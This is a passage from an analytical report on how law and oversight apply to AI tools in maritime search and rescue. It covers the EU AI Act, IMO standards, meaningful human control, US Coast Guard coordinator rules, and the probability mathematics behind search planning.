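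Point 5(d) applies less clearly to automatic alerts. It refers to calls by people, but a distress beacon that floats free of a sinking ship starts transmitting without anyone calling. Software that sorted only beacon alerts might therefore fall outside the part about calls, though it could still fall under the part about dispatch if it determined which alert got the helicopter. An alarm filter that handled only faults in the radio network would fall outside both parts. In practice, one filter may handle all of these, and the strictest rule would then presumably govern the whole product.

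Where the Act does cover a filter, Article 14 would in effect require its maker to keep the full list of alarms accessible to the officer, and the RCC would need to train officers to open that list.

There are other reasons why a search planner may not count as high-risk AI. The Act's definition of AI requires that a system *infer* how to produce its output, and its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. The drift programs that rescue services now use mostly seem to be of that kind. A planner that had learned from past searches would probably count as AI, but not necessarily as high-risk, because it would draw a search area rather than dispatch a lifeboat. If it also chose which craft to send and in what order, it would be much closer to high-risk, and the provider's best defence would be that the SMC approves the plan. The strength of that defence depends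 on whether the SMC examines the plan or just accepts it.

AI lookouts have the weakest coverage, although missing a person in the water can be as deadly as missing a call. Point 5(d) does not cover a camera system that marks possible swimmers, because the system neither classifies calls nor dispatches anyone. Point 7(d) of Annex III might, since it covers AI that authorities use to detect people in the context of migration, asylum or border control. The same detector could therefore be high-risk on a border patrol but not on a volunteer lifeboat, even if both crews were looking for the same raft. The provider's stated purpose would matter a great deal for a ship like the Dattilo, whose drones can switch from monitoring traffic to a rescue.

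The lookout might also be high-risk as part of a regulated product. The European Commission's *Union submission to the 111th session of the International Maritime Organization's Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) explains that the Act's high-risk requirements apply to marine equipment only indirectly. The Commission must take them into account when it writes technical and testing standards under the EU's separate directive on marine equipment. Human oversight would become a condition for an AI-equipped radar only once those standards included it. The directive covers navigation and radio equipment, but a stand-alone camera that looks for swimmers may not fit any of its categories. In that case, neither law would require the camera's maker to show that a crew can oversee it.

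The Commission must issue guidelines with examples of what is and isn't high-risk, and one example from sea rescue would settle several of these points. Without one, a cautious RCC can treat every tool that affects who gets help, or how soon, as if Article 14 applied.

### A worldwide standard for AI on ships

The European Commission document is also the proposal that the IMRF warned its members about. In it, the Commission and all 27 EU states ask the IMO to develop performance standards for AI in navigation and communication equipment. They argue that SOLAS and the IMO's safety management code do not provide a comprehensive framework for such systems, and that the new voluntary code for autonomous ships will not fill the gap.

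The standards would apply to AI with a safety function, such as software that classifies objects on a radar or prioritises distress alerts on the bridge. Operators would have to be able to understand the system's behaviour, monitor it and intervene effectively. Makers would also have to manage the quality of their training data and keep records that let investigators reconstruct events. The document warns that crews may accept wrong output without question, or distrust the system so much that they ignore a valid warning.

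The proposal is narrower than the IMRF's briefing to its members suggested. It defines the equipment as bridge and radio installations on board ships, so it would not cover software that sorts alerts in a shore watchroom, even if it covered a nearly identical program on a ship's bridge. Shore services might still use the standard when they buy software, because they have nothing better.

The result would be a recommendation, which does not bind governments. Under the proposal, however, governments would apply it when they approve equipment under SOLAS, so manufacturers that need this approval would in practice have to follow it. The EU states suggested doing the work in 2027 and 2028. It is unclear whether the Maritime Safety Committee agreed to the proposal at its May 2026 session. InterManager's summary of the session's decisions covers the code for autonomous ships but does not mention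 this proposal.

### How much could an RCC hand over today?

Under current law, an RCC in an EU country cannot give every decision to software. The SAR Convention requires trained people in the watchroom at all hours. Software cannot serve as on-scene coordinator, and relay posts cannot let a filter hold back distress alerts. The RCC also cannot prevent a ship's master from taking a decision that the master judges necessary to save life.

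A rescue service could probably automate much of its work within those limits. Neither treaty clearly forbids software to set the emergency phase, draw the search area or choose which craft to send while trained officers are present. Nor does either treaty require that those officers understand the output, have time to check it or be free to reject it. National law or the service's own rules might require this, and from December 2027 the AI Act should require it for tools that classify emergency calls or dispatch rescuers.

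The other sources, namely the Cagliari conclusion, the IMRF's rule, and the EU states' statement to the IMO that the human operator "remains central to safe ship operations", are only declarations. The manuals' appeals to judgement are somewhat stronger, because rescue services train their staff by them and an inquiry can ask why someone ignored them. But at present the law protects the officers' presence in the watchroom much better than it protects their power to overrule the software there.

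## What does meaningful human control require during a rescue?

*Meaningful human control* means that a person has the knowledge, time and authority to change the outcome and can be held responsible for it. An officer can be in the watchroom all night, as the SAR Convention requires, and still have very little control over what the software there does.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. In 2013 Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, called for such control over individual attacks. That November the states party to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to hold talks on autonomous weapons, and the phrase soon spread among delegations. A soldier who fires whenever a computer indicates a target, knowing nothing else about it, is in the loop because the weapon can't fire without him. His control isn't meaningful,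 because he has no basis for refusing.

### Reasons, and a person who understands

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) defined the phrase more exactly in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. They used this theory to derive two conditions for machines, which they call *tracking* and *tracing*.

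A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. On the night of the overdue fishing boat, the news that the third man was in the water gave the SMC a reason to search differently, because a swimmer drifts differently from a raft and dies sooner than someone in one. A planning program that could not take in this fact would keep planning searches for a raft, and it would fail the tracking condition even if the SMC approved every plan.

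The tracing condition requires that, for any outcome, at least one person who designed or used the system understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Suppose a manager bought an alarm filter without learning what it misses, and the officers who use it have learned this but can't change its settings. It is then hard to trace a missed call to anyone who had both authority over the filter and an understanding of its limits.

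Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, so a drone that chose its own tracks could satisfy both. In this respect the account is more permissive than the IMRF's "assist, not replace". It is also stricter, because a planner could fail both conditions even if it waited for the SMC to approve its plan with a click.

It is also hard to apply. The relevant reasons might be those of the SMC, the pilot, the software's designer or the government that pays for the service, and they can conflict. An SMC may want the helicopter to search for another half hour when the pilot wants to keep that fuel for the flight home. A system can't respond fully to both, and the two conditions alone don't settle whether it should follow the SMC or the pilot.

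### When waiting is not the safe choice

Much of this applies to rescue as well as weapons. A coordinator who approves a search area without knowing what the software left out is in much the same position as the soldier at the fire button. It is similarly tempting to keep a person in place mainly as a backstop. Molloy (2025), in *The transformation of maritime operations*, argues that shipping's current rules and design methods do too little to enable human oversight, yet rely on operators to protect everyone from a system's bad behaviour. Molloy works on the safety of autonomous systems at the University of York, but his blog post gives no cases, so it is an informed opinion about shipping in general and not a finding about rescue.

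The largest difference between combat and rescue is what happens when a person hesitates. A soldier who is unsure can usually hold fire, which may spare someone who should not have been killed. There are exceptions, such as when a missile is approaching the soldier's ship. A rescue officer who is unsure and waits may let a crew drown. Requiring a person to approve every action protects people from software that does too much, but not from software or an officer that does too little.

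Control in a rescue has to include the power to start an action as well as to stop one. If the software makes no recommendation, the officer must still be able to send the lifeboat. Mistakes also differ in how easily people can undo them. A lifeboat launched unnecessarily can turn back, although its crew has run some risk and it was briefly unavailable for other emergencies. If the launch is delayed by two hours, the crew can't recover that time. This suggests that human approval matters more when software recommends waiting, downgrading or stopping than when it recommends sending help.

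Rescue also avoids part of the moral objection to autonomous weapons. Some opponents hold that letting a machine choose who dies offends human dignity, however accurate the machine is. Few people awaiting rescue would object to a machine choosing to look for them. But the objection regains some of its force when rescuers stop searching because of a machine's output.

### Five tests for one decision

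Tracking and tracing apply to a whole system, including its design. A rescue service also needs something it can check for one decision on one night. Five tests are a reasonable translation:

1. The person knows what the system does and what it tends to miss.
2. The person sees the evidence behind the output.
3. The person has time to consider it.
4. The person can overrule the system.
5. The person is on record as responsible.

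To meet the tracking condition, the person overseeing the AI needs evidence, time and the power to overrule it, so that their reasons can affect the outcome. Knowledge and a record make tracing possible. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses some of these requirements.

An SMC can pass the knowledge test without understanding the mathematics inside a program. Few could derive a drift program's equations, but a good SMC knows that its answer is no more accurate than the last known position. With the Gothenburg transcription system, a skipper who calmly reported water in the engine room might have used none of the marked words, so an unmarked call was weak evidence that the vessel was safe. A service could check its officers' knowledge by playing them recorded calls and asking them to predict which ones the software will mark.

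The evidence test requires the officer to have the recording, the image or the original position report as well as the software's conclusion. A confidence score of 90% is not enough, because it comes from the system the officer is trying to check.

The time an officer has for each decision depends on workload as well as urgency. An officer who gets forty flagged calls in an hour has 90 seconds for each, even with nothing else to do, and could spend all of it listening twice to one garbled message. But an SMC who takes twenty minutes to confirm a correct recommendation delays help to the casualty. The officer needs enough time to notice a serious error, which is much less than the time needed to be certain.

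Coordinators who can overrule software can do harm if they don't know enough to judge its output. *Restoring Coast Guard search and rescue proficiency*, an opinion piece in Professional Mariner, warns that inexperienced search and rescue mission coordinators (SMCs) may ignore the output of search planning software and search for hours or even days longer than necessary. Its author, Drew Casey, spent several years as an SMC before he retired from the US Coast Guard in 2021. He says this transfers risk to the crews, who have to keep searching in dangerous seas, even though a longer search looks cautious. He gives no figures for how often it happens.

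Small details of a program's design can also make it harder for officers to overrule it. If an officer can accept a recommendation with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, tired officers will tend to accept. A rescue service that wants a logged reason for every rejection could also ask for a line explaining every acceptance.

The rescue service needs to record who is responsible before an incident. If it starts looking for that person only after a death, it may settle on whoever touched the screen last, even if that officer couldn't have known the output was wrong. Naming someone in advance doesn't make up for failing the other tests, however. An SMC with full authority who first sees the search plan thirty seconds before the aircraft needs it has too little time to check it, and so is responsible in name only.

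These tests are demanding, and officers without AI sometimes fail them, for instance when three calls come in at once. The fair comparison is therefore between the control an officer has with the software and the control the same officer would have without it. Passing the tests shows only that a person could have made the decision differently, not that the decision was good.

### Where approval becomes a formality

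The table applies the tests to five decisions. The times are rough estimates for a case like the overdue fishing boat, and the last column shows which test would fail.

| Decision | Who decides | Time available | AI's possible part | What would make approval a formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading the incident | The officer on watch, then the SMC | Minutes | Rates the report and suggests an emergency phase | The officer sees the grade but can't hear the call (evidence) |
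| Choosing the search area | The SMC | Up to an hour before the first search, hours between later ones | Draws the area and divides it among the craft | The SMC gets one finished map when the craft are already waiting for it (time) |
| Sending a crew into danger | The SMC requests it; the coxswain, pilot or master decides whether to go | Minutes | Estimates the danger to the crew and the odds of finding survivors | The crew expects trouble for refusing a mission that the software rated as safe (overruling) |
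| Confirming a sighting | The observer or drone operator | Seconds, or minutes if the craft can turn back | Marks possible people in the image | The operator doesn't know which conditions produce false marks (knowledge) |
| Ending the search | The SMC or a more senior official | Hours to days | Estimates survival time and the chance that more searching will succeed | A senior official signs a summary that the watch prepared, and each assumes that the other checked it (record) |

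Grading emergencies in the United States has recently come to depend more on judgement. Coast Guard policy used to require staff to assume distress when an alert came in certain forms. The U.S. Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 037/26* (2026), a message to all its units in February, ended that requirement. Staff must now evaluate every emergency notification promptly and choose the phase from the "totality of the circumstances". Shapiro (2026), in *Coast Guard begins modernizing search and rescue policy*, describes the change as part of the service's biggest overhaul of rescue policy in over three decades and writes that decision-makers will now consider several factors before they commit people and craft.

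The change gives officers more control over which phase they assign to an alert, but it may also give software more influence. When the old policy told an officer to assume distress, a software rating of "probably false" didn't justify a lower phase. Now the officer can consider that rating along with the other circumstances. An automatic rule sends crews out unnecessarily, but it also sets a minimum response that doesn't depend on how tired the officer is or how persuasive the software's output looks. A service that drops such a rule and then adopts alert-rating software needs to apply the evidence test more strictly than before.

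The search and rescue mission coordinator and the pilot share the decision to send a crew into danger, but they need different evidence. The coordinator has to judge how likely it is that someone is alive, and the pilot has to judge whether the helicopter can get there and back. Separate estimates would serve both better than one combined score, in which a high chance of finding survivors could hide a high chance of losing the aircraft.

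An observer may have only seconds to judge a sighting. An aircraft flying at 120 knots covers about 60 metres a second, so if the software marks an object 500 metres ahead, the aircraft will pass over it in roughly eight seconds. The observer can't examine much in that time but can ask the pilot to turn back, and so only has to decide whether the mark deserves a second look. Turning back for a false mark takes a few minutes, so this works as long as false marks are rare.

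Decisions to end a search usually take much longer. *U.S. Coast Guard suspends search for crew of capsized vessel offshore Saipan* (Robertson, 2026) includes an SMC's description of the search for the missing crew of the cargo vessel Mariana, in which Coast Guard crews and their partners searched for over 100 hours and covered more than 135,000 square nautical miles. Someone other than the SMC may make the final decision. *ICAO NACC SAR Implementation Workshop* (Samp, 2023) lists an "Official with Suspension Authority" alongside the SMC in the Coast Guard's arrangements. An official who joins the case on its fourth day has time to examine it but may know it only from a summary. If software wrote that summary, the official should at least find out which parts of the search area the craft never covered.

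### A coordinator outside the watch

The US Coast Guard has a safeguard that is relevant to several of these tests, though the service did not design it with today's AI in mind. Its 2022 rules, in the Coast Guard's addendum to the national rescue manual, kept the SMC outside the watch that plans the search, required a written designation for each SMC and set training standards.

Casey explains in Professional Mariner that the SMC stays off the watch team to keep an "unbiased, independent perspective". By the time the watch has a plan for the missing fishing boat, its members may have spent an hour assuming that it sank on the bank. An SMC who hasn't spent that hour with them is more likely to ask whether anyone has tried the harbours to the north.

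A written designation records who the SMC is. The U.S. Coast Guard changed the wording of its 2009 addendum to define the SMC more clearly as a particular individual. In the same edition, it made the Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System (SAROPS) its primary tool for planning searches. A later Coast Guard notice, *ACN 071/19* (2019), dealt with designating SMCs and search suspension officials when a unit changes commander, which is a likely time for such a record to go out of date.

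Training was the weakest of the three safeguards, by Casey's account. He writes that the service had no formal standard for on-the-job training, and that some people became SMCs after a few weeks and a handful of cases. Some senior officers had their first exposure to search planning when they took posts that let them suspend a search. His article is undated, and the Coast Guard may have fixed some of these problems since he wrote it.

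The U.S. Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 294/23* (2023) deleted the 2022 wording on these points in August 2023 and put new text on an internal website, with the stated aim of clarifying the SMC's role and setting training and certification standards. Military SMCs could keep their designation until they moved to another unit, while civilians had three years to complete a new appendix. *ALCOAST 333/24* (2024) extended these rules for another year, with a commitment to include them in the next addendum and a separate training instruction.

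The U.S. Coast Guard issued both documents in February 2026. The separate instruction now contains the training standards, which cover SMCs, officials who can suspend a search, and SAR Mission Managers, a new qualification for watch staff who plan and manage the response. The Coast Guard also restored the requirements for keeping skills current, which it had waived, and gave SMCs and Mission Managers until 30 September 2026 to meet them. The improvement may take a while to reach every watchroom, because staff who already held a watch qualification became Mission Managers automatically and have up to three years to complete the new requirements, unless they transfer sooner.

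It is less clear whether the other two rules survive. The February message lists SMCs and Mission Managers separately, with different duties, and allows a Mission Manager to hold a watch position. This suggests that the SMC is probably still separate from the watch. But the message does not mention a rule that keeps the SMC off the watch, or one that requires designation in writing, and it refers staff to an internal portal for current guidance. The addendum it announced is also only an interim edition. The Coast Guard expected to finish the overhaul in July 2026, while Shapiro, writing in late May, expected an updated addendum "later this year". The public notices therefore confirm only one of the three safeguards, and a casualty's family would have to ask the Coast Guard about the other two.

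### Two people reading one screen

Even if the Coast Guard has kept the SMC outside the watch, that separation protects much less against mistakes in information that the watch and the SMC both read than against mistakes that a fresh mind would notice.

The chance that an error gets past both the watch and the SMC is the chance that the watch misses it, multiplied by the chance that the SMC misses it *given that the watch already has*. Suppose each would accept a badly wrong search area one time in five. If their mistakes are independent, both accept it one time in twenty-five (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). But if they read the same AI output, whatever misled the watch will often mislead the SMC too. Suppose the SMC now misses 80% of the errors that the watch missed, rather than 20%. Both then accept the wrong area about one time in six (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16). These numbers are invented, but the effect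 doesn't depend on the exact values.

Some of this dependence existed before AI. An SMC at home at night relies on what the watch says over the phone, and both may already be using the same planning program. AI could make the dependence worse by combining reports before anyone reads them. In the case of the fishing boat, software might merge the trawler skipper's sighting with an earlier position from a crewman's phone and display a single shaded patch of sea. The watch and the SMC could then discuss that patch without learning that the two reports conflicted.

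Adding more senior reviewers gives a decision more authority but no new evidence if they look at the same map as the local command. This applies even to the district commands, which sit above the local ones and which Casey describes as the last line of defence in major cases.

An SMC can regain some independence by reading the original reports and marking a rough search area before looking at the software's version. This takes a few minutes, and a large difference between the two gives the SMC something specific to ask about. The watch could also start its briefing with the reports that went into the software and any that were discarded. When there are hours to spare, as there usually are before ending a search, a second planner could repeat the calculation from different assumptions. If a crew may be in the water now, the SMC can send the lifeboat based on the shared output and check the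 reports while it is on its way.

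## What must the planner judge when software draws the search area?

If an SMC's rough sketch of the search area differs from the software's, the SMC needs to know why. The program's arithmetic is more reliable than a tired officer's. But the program relies on positions, times and guesses that someone typed in, and its map looks just as finished when those guesses are bad.

SAROPS is the US Coast Guard's main planning program. The Coast Guard's *Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System (SAROPS)* calls it a *Monte Carlo* system, which means it simulates thousands of randomly varied versions of the accident and shows where they end up.

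### From the last known position to a map

A plan starts with the last known position, its time, and how wrong both might be. The trawler skipper who saw the fishing boat at four o'clock could easily be a mile or ten minutes out. Radio bearings have errors too. The U.S. Coast Guard (2009) told planners to allow four degrees either side of a bearing from its coastal radio network, unless a station had its own figure. At 20 nautical miles, that is about 1.4 miles each way. The Coast Guard also cautioned planners about ruling out an area because a particular station had heard nothing.

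The planner next considers the scenarios, which are accounts of what might have happened. The boat may have lost power on the bank and drifted, or it may have sailed on and got into trouble further along its route. SAROPS can handle several scenarios at once. It can also model how the boat moved before the accident and which hazards it might have met. The planner gives each scenario a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

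The program then works out the drift. Current carries everything in the water. Wind pushes whatever sticks out of the water, an effect called *leeway*, so a raft and a swimmer who start together soon separate. In an invented example, the current runs east at 0.5 knots, and a 20-knot westerly wind pushes a raft at 3% of the wind's speed and a swimmer at 1%. The raft moves east at 1.1 knots and the swimmer at 0.7. After six hours the raft has gone 6.6 nautical miles and the swimmer 4.2. A planner who enters the wrong type of object will therefore put the search in the wrong place even if the forecast is perfect.

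Small errors in the drift also add up over time. *Review of Search Theory* (Frost and Stone, 2001), a study two contractors wrote for the Coast Guard's research centre, illustrates older planning methods with drift errors of 12.5% and 30% of the distance drifted. For the raft, those errors are about 0.8 and 2 miles. A circle with the larger error as its radius has nearly six times the area of one with the smaller, so the same aircraft would search it far more thinly.

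Monte Carlo programs represent all this uncertainty with *particles*. If there are 10,000 particles and the planner gives the first scenario a weight of 0.7, about 7,000 of them follow that scenario. Each has its own starting time and place within the margins of error and its own slightly different drift. The program moves the particles hour by hour, and if the inputs are right, the crew is most likely to be where the particles are densest. The result can have two clumps or a long tail, which a circle drawn by hand would not show.

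SAROPS takes wind and current from a data server, but planners can also sketch them in by hand, so what the map shows may be somebody's estimate. Planners can check it during a search by dropping several marker buoys that report their own positions, as the 2009 rules advised. If the buoys end up three miles from where the program predicted, the SMC has evidence of how the water is actually moving, which colleagues could not get by reviewing the map.

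### How much sea can one aircraft search?

As well as a map of likely positions, the planner needs to know how well each craft can search in order to divide the search craft among those positions. *Sweep width* expresses this as a distance. A craft with a sweep width of half a mile finds as many objects as one that spots everything within a quarter of a mile on each side and nothing beyond. The figure depends on the object, the weather and the crew's equipment, and measuring it for an AI camera requires trials at sea.

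It also depends on how crews set that equipment. In November 2025, the IMRF proposed to the IAMSAR Manual working group, meeting in Sydney, that rescue centres remind ships and rescue craft to tune their radar to pick up survivors' radar transponders. The group asked for draft wording for its 2026 meeting. A planner who enters the sweep width of a well-tuned radar for a ship whose radar is badly tuned will overestimate how well the ship has searched.

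*Coverage* compares the area a craft has effectively swept with the area it was supposed to search:

C = sweep width × length of track ÷ area

An aircraft that searches at 100 knots for four hours flies 400 miles of track. With a sweep width of 0.5 miles, it effectively sweeps 200 square miles. If its search area is also 200 square miles, coverage is 1.

Coverage of 1 does not mean that the crew will certainly find the boat. Tracks overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and observers blink or look at the wrong patch. Under *random search*, a cautious assumption that treats the track as if it were scattered over the area, the probability of detection is:

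detection = 1 − e^(−C)

The formula follows from cutting the track into *n* short pieces. Each piece has a C/n chance of finding the object, so the chance that all of them miss is (1 − C/n)^n. As the pieces get shorter, this approaches e^(−C). With C = 1, the chance of a miss is 0.368 and the chance of detection is 0.632. Doubling the coverage with a second flight raises detection only to 0.865, because much of that flight goes over water that the first flight searched well enough.

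Evenly spaced parallel tracks do better than random search. Bernard Koopman, the mathematician behind much of the early theory, modelled visual search along such tracks. His model gives a detection probability of about 0.79 for the same coverage in good conditions. Rough weather and uneven flying lower the real figure towards that of random search.

Detection is only useful if the crew is in the area at all. The chance that they are is the *probability of containment*, and the two multiply:

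success = containment × detection

### The same flight with two different weights

Suppose the SMC has one aircraft to search for the overdue fishing boat, and the two scenarios put the crew in separate areas. The SMC gives a weight of 0.7 to the scenario in which the boat lost power (area A) and 0.3 to the one in which it sailed on (area B). Each area covers 200 square miles, and conditions are the same in both. For simplicity, this example ignores further drift.

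The aircraft searches A with a coverage of 1. The probability of detection is 0.632, so the chance of success is 0.7 × 0.632 = 0.442. If the crew finds nothing, A becomes less likely but is far from ruled out. Its remaining weight is 0.7 × 0.368 = 0.258, and B still has 0.3. Dividing each by their total of 0.558 gives 0.462 for A and 0.538 for B. B is now the more likely area, although the aircraft searched only A.

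Now suppose that A deserved a weight of only 0.4. The same flight with the same alert crew would then have had a success chance of 0.253. The program multiplied correctly both times, but the map would not have shown the difference.

The planner can guard against a doubtful weight by dividing the flight. The table compares four ways of using it.

| How the aircraft spends the flight | Success if A deserves 0.7 | Success if A deserves 0.4 |
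|---|---|---|
| All over A | 0.442 | 0.253 |
| 92% over A, 8% over B | 0.444 | 0.285 |
| Half over each area | 0.393 | 0.393 |
| All over B | 0.190 | 0.379 |

The second row is the best possible division for a weight of 0.7. An optimising program would find it and gain 0.002 over searching only A. Dividing the flight equally loses about 0.05 if 0.7 was right and gains 0.14 if the weight should have been 0.4. An SMC who finds the two weights equally plausible should enter their average, 0.55, and the best plan then spends about 60% of the flight over A. A planner therefore doesn't need a special method for handling doubt, but does need to acknowledge it before entering the weight.

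A single case can't show whether 0.7 was the right weight, because the boat is in one place or the other. The usual test is whether, among many cases in which planners enter 0.7, the boat followed that scenario about 70% of the time. A rescue service could check this if it kept the original weights and compared them with where people were found. One service might wait years for enough cases, so pooling records with other services would help. According to the IMRF, the experts in Sydney agreed that rescue services need a global system for sharing lessons more quickly, but they insisted on anonymity and careful fact-checking. Planners' weights would fit well in such a system.

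### A scenario that nobody entered

Failed searches can correct a wrong weight to some extent, because they move probability towards the other scenario. But a missing scenario has a weight of zero, which won't change however many searches fail.

Suppose the SMC overlooked a third scenario, with a true weight of 0.1, in which the boat turned north to shelter and sank outside both areas. A and B should then have had weights of 0.63 and 0.27. The aircraft now searches each area twice, which brings coverage to 2 in both, and finds nothing. The program still divides all the probability between A and B, and puts A back at 0.7. But the correct probability of the northern scenario has risen from 0.1 to 0.45, which makes it the most likely of the three.

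An officer's ability to ring people back matters most here. The skipper's sister might mention that he always runs for the same bay when the wind shifts, and the officer can turn that into a scenario. Software could usefully list what happened in similar cases, since officers under pressure forget possibilities too. A reminder to go through the scenarios again after two failed searches would also be easy to build in.

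The 2009 rules told planners to consider oil platforms, buoys, sandbars and other fixed objects that survivors might reach during a search. A drift model could carry its particles past a buoy that a survivor was holding on to.

### Why a hand-drawn area can mislead

Frost and Stone give good reasons not to judge the program against an experienced planner's own sketch, even though the inputs need so much checking.

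The Coast Guard first applied search theory to rescue in about 1957. Planners had no computers, so the service simplified the mathematics until people could do it by hand. The method suited the technology of its day but could handle only the simplest cases. Some time after 1963, people added their own modifications to handle harder ones. Frost and Stone call the Min/Max technique the most notorious of these. It started from the least and greatest plausible drift, and it broke assumptions the original method depended on. Later repairs did not always help.

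Early planning software repeated some of these mistakes. The first program, in about 1970, was basically the modified hand method in electronic form. A second program a few years later used simulation, but even in 2001 most planning tools still copied the hand method. The tool that followed it most closely suffered most from its limits. Frost and Stone remark that the service was using more advanced techniques to predict where spilled oil would go than to find people. They recommended a new tool based on simulation, and SAROPS is such a tool. Both specialised in this kind of planning and might be expected to favour it, but their complaint that one method contradicts its own assumptions is mathematical.

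Officers can also distrust a program when it is right. The 2009 rules warned that a SAROPS plan for people in the water might not look intuitive where currents vary sharply from place to place, because it might space the tracks more than 0.1 miles apart. They told planners to examine such a plan carefully before discounting it. Wider spacing can give a better chance of success, even though it looks careless when the object is a head among waves. Suppose the casualty is equally likely to be anywhere in an area, and the aircraft can cover all of it at C = 0.5, which gives a 0.393 chance of success. If the aircraft searches only half the area, with tracks twice as close, the chance of detecting a casualty there rises to 0.632. But the casualty has only a half chance of being there, so the chance of success falls to 0.316.

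If the sketch and the program disagree, the planner therefore has reason to look for the cause, which may be the planner's own intuition. The SMC can change one input at a time and see how the map changes. If lowering the weight of A from 0.7 to 0.5 barely shifts the search area, the SMC can spend the time on something else. If the area moves to the other side of the bank, it is worth making another phone call to check the weight.

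### What would machine learning add?

The calculations described so far use rules that people wrote. The U.S. Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 434/24* (2024) lists a cleaner interface, a simpler workflow and faster performance as the improvements in SAROPS 3.0, the new web-based version, but does not list machine learning. Wills also names no rescue centre that plans its searches with AI, so the benefits of planning with machine learning remain mostly hypothetical.

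Machine learning could help predict drift. Engineers normally estimate leeway by putting rafts, dummies and small boats in the sea and measuring how the wind moves them. Developers could instead train a model on many recorded tracks, along with the wind, waves and currents at the time, and it could pick up effects that the standard formulas leave out. They could then test the model on tracks left out of training and measure how far its predictions were from the real positions.

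That test is useful but can overstate the model's accuracy. Most long tracks come from instrumented buoys, which do not drift like a half-flooded fishing boat. A search plan also depends on the spread of the prediction, not just its centre. A new model that is off by two miles on average places the centre better than an old one that is off by three, but if it underestimates its own error and draws a circle of one mile, crews will concentrate their search in the wrong water. A fair comparison would measure how often the object was inside the search area that each model would have drawn.

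Real cases are harder to learn from because the service often has only a rough idea of where and when the drift began, and it knows where the drift ended only if crews find someone. Records of successful searches therefore contain too many easy drifts. An RCC could get better evidence by running a learned model alongside its existing program during live incidents, without letting the model affect the search, and comparing the two maps whenever somebody is found.

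Automatic route planning is the other obvious use. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries a huge number of routes in a simulated sea and scores higher for routes that are more likely to pass over the target. Once trained, it could replan within seconds when an aircraft drops out, or keep six drones from searching the same water.

In simulation, though, the program is usually scored on the same map it plans with, so a good score doesn't show that the map was right. The gains also vary a lot. In the example with two areas, dividing the flight perfectly added 0.002 to the chance of success. Flying evenly spaced tracks over A would add 0.11 if that raised detection from 0.632 to 0.79. Changing the weight from 0.4 to 0.7 moved the figure by 0.19. Clever routing would help more on a map with many small patches of high probability than in this example. But an RCC with little money for planning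 might gain more from a second officer who phones harbours than from a better route.

### When the aircraft flies a different pattern

Even a good plan fails if the craft doesn't follow it. A flight management system is a cockpit computer that stores a route and guides the aircraft along it. Some can also generate search patterns, and the IMRF reported that these patterns can leave parts of a search area uncovered. A British paper raised the problem at the Sydney meeting in November 2025.

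The IMRF will look into whether navigation systems on ships have similar problems. Its account does not identify the systems, report how much water they left out, or link the fault to a death.

Suppose an aircraft's system leaves out one fifth of area A and flies the rest as planned. The probability of detection over the whole area falls to 0.8 × 0.632 = 0.506, and the chance of success is 0.354 instead of 0.442. The larger harm comes when the SMC records A as fully searched, because the program then lowers A's weight to 0.462 and recommends B next. Crews would go to B and leave the most promising water unsearched. If the SMC had known about the gap, A would have stayed ahead at 0.536. The missed strip alone would have held 0.217 of the probability, but the program gives it only 0.092.

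This fault can occur without AI, and a better AI planner would not fix it. The remedy is to record the track the aircraft actually flew and lay it over the plan before updating the map. A person can then spot a missing strip in seconds, and a simple program could flag it automatically.

Drift can also open gaps in a search, even when a craft follows its pattern exactly. A ship making 10 knots takes an hour to cover a 10-mile track. If the tracks are half a mile apart and a raft drifts at 1.1 knots in the direction the ship is working across the area, the raft moves more than a mile in the time the ship advances half a mile, so it can stay ahead of the search. An aircraft at 100 knots finishes the same track in six minutes, while the raft moves only about 0.1 miles. Planners have to notice the problem before they can avoid it by turning the pattern or letting it move with the expected drift.

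### Practice with invented drifts

Planners see few difficult searches in a year, so they need exercises. The 2009 rules required watch staff to complete at least two practice plans in SAROPS every quarter. A later edition required watch staff and SMCs to complete and evaluate drift scenarios each quarter.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 223/25* (May 2025) introduced a shared national scenario as one of the three scenarios each group had to complete. The package contains a case and a briefing template for the planner, an email and guide for the SMC, and a review for the whole crew, so the planner and the SMC practise their separate parts of the same case. The Coast Guard said it aimed to make training consistent and cut administrative work.

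Staff had to complete their required drift scenarios in SAROPS 3.0, to get used to it, while version 2.5 remained the only one authorised for operations. The U.S. Coast Guard was replacing 2.5 because its underlying mapping software was becoming obsolete and a defence data service it relied on was due to close. The Coast Guard expected 3.0 to be fully operational by the end of September 2025. Practising early makes sense before a change like this, but for several months an officer could meet the requirement without using the version they would need in a real rescue.

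In February 2026, the U.S. Coast Guard restored requirements for keeping skills current that it had waived in December 2024. Its announcement does not specify the requirements, and the drift scenarios were still compulsory under the May 2025 message, so the waiver may not have affected those scenarios.

A national scenario could also measure how much planners' weights vary, which local exercises can't. Many planners would work from the same reports, and the service could collect each planner's weights before they see anyone else's. If half of them give the drifting boat 0.7 and the other half 0.4, the choice of officer on duty matters more than most improvements to the software, and headquarters would have a good reason to teach planners how to choose weights. Agreement would be less informative, since a whole service can learn the same bad habit. Some scenarios should therefore come from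 closed cases in which the service knows where the boat was.

### When does a search end?

Planners must judge the numbers most carefully when they consider suspending a search. The SAR Convention's test is whether all reasonable hope has passed, and it sets no percentage for the SMC or for the official who may have to sign the suspension.

The software gives the chance that the searches so far would have found the crew and the chance that another search will. Suppose the aircraft has made two flights over each of the two original areas and found nothing. Coverage is 2 in both areas, so the searches had a 0.865 chance of finding anyone who was there.

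The second number depends on whether the planner calculates it before the first flight or after four have failed. Before the first flight, the chance that the first four would fail and a fifth, over A, would succeed was 0.135 × 0.442, or about 0.06. The four failed flights reduced the probability in A and B by the same proportion, so if the crew is still afloat in one of them, the probability for A is again 0.7 and the fifth flight has the same chance of success as the first, 0.442. Frost and Stone illustrate both versions of the probability map after a failed search, one left unscaled and one rescaled to total 1 again. An official will probably stop the search if shown 6% for the fifth flight and continue if shown 44%.

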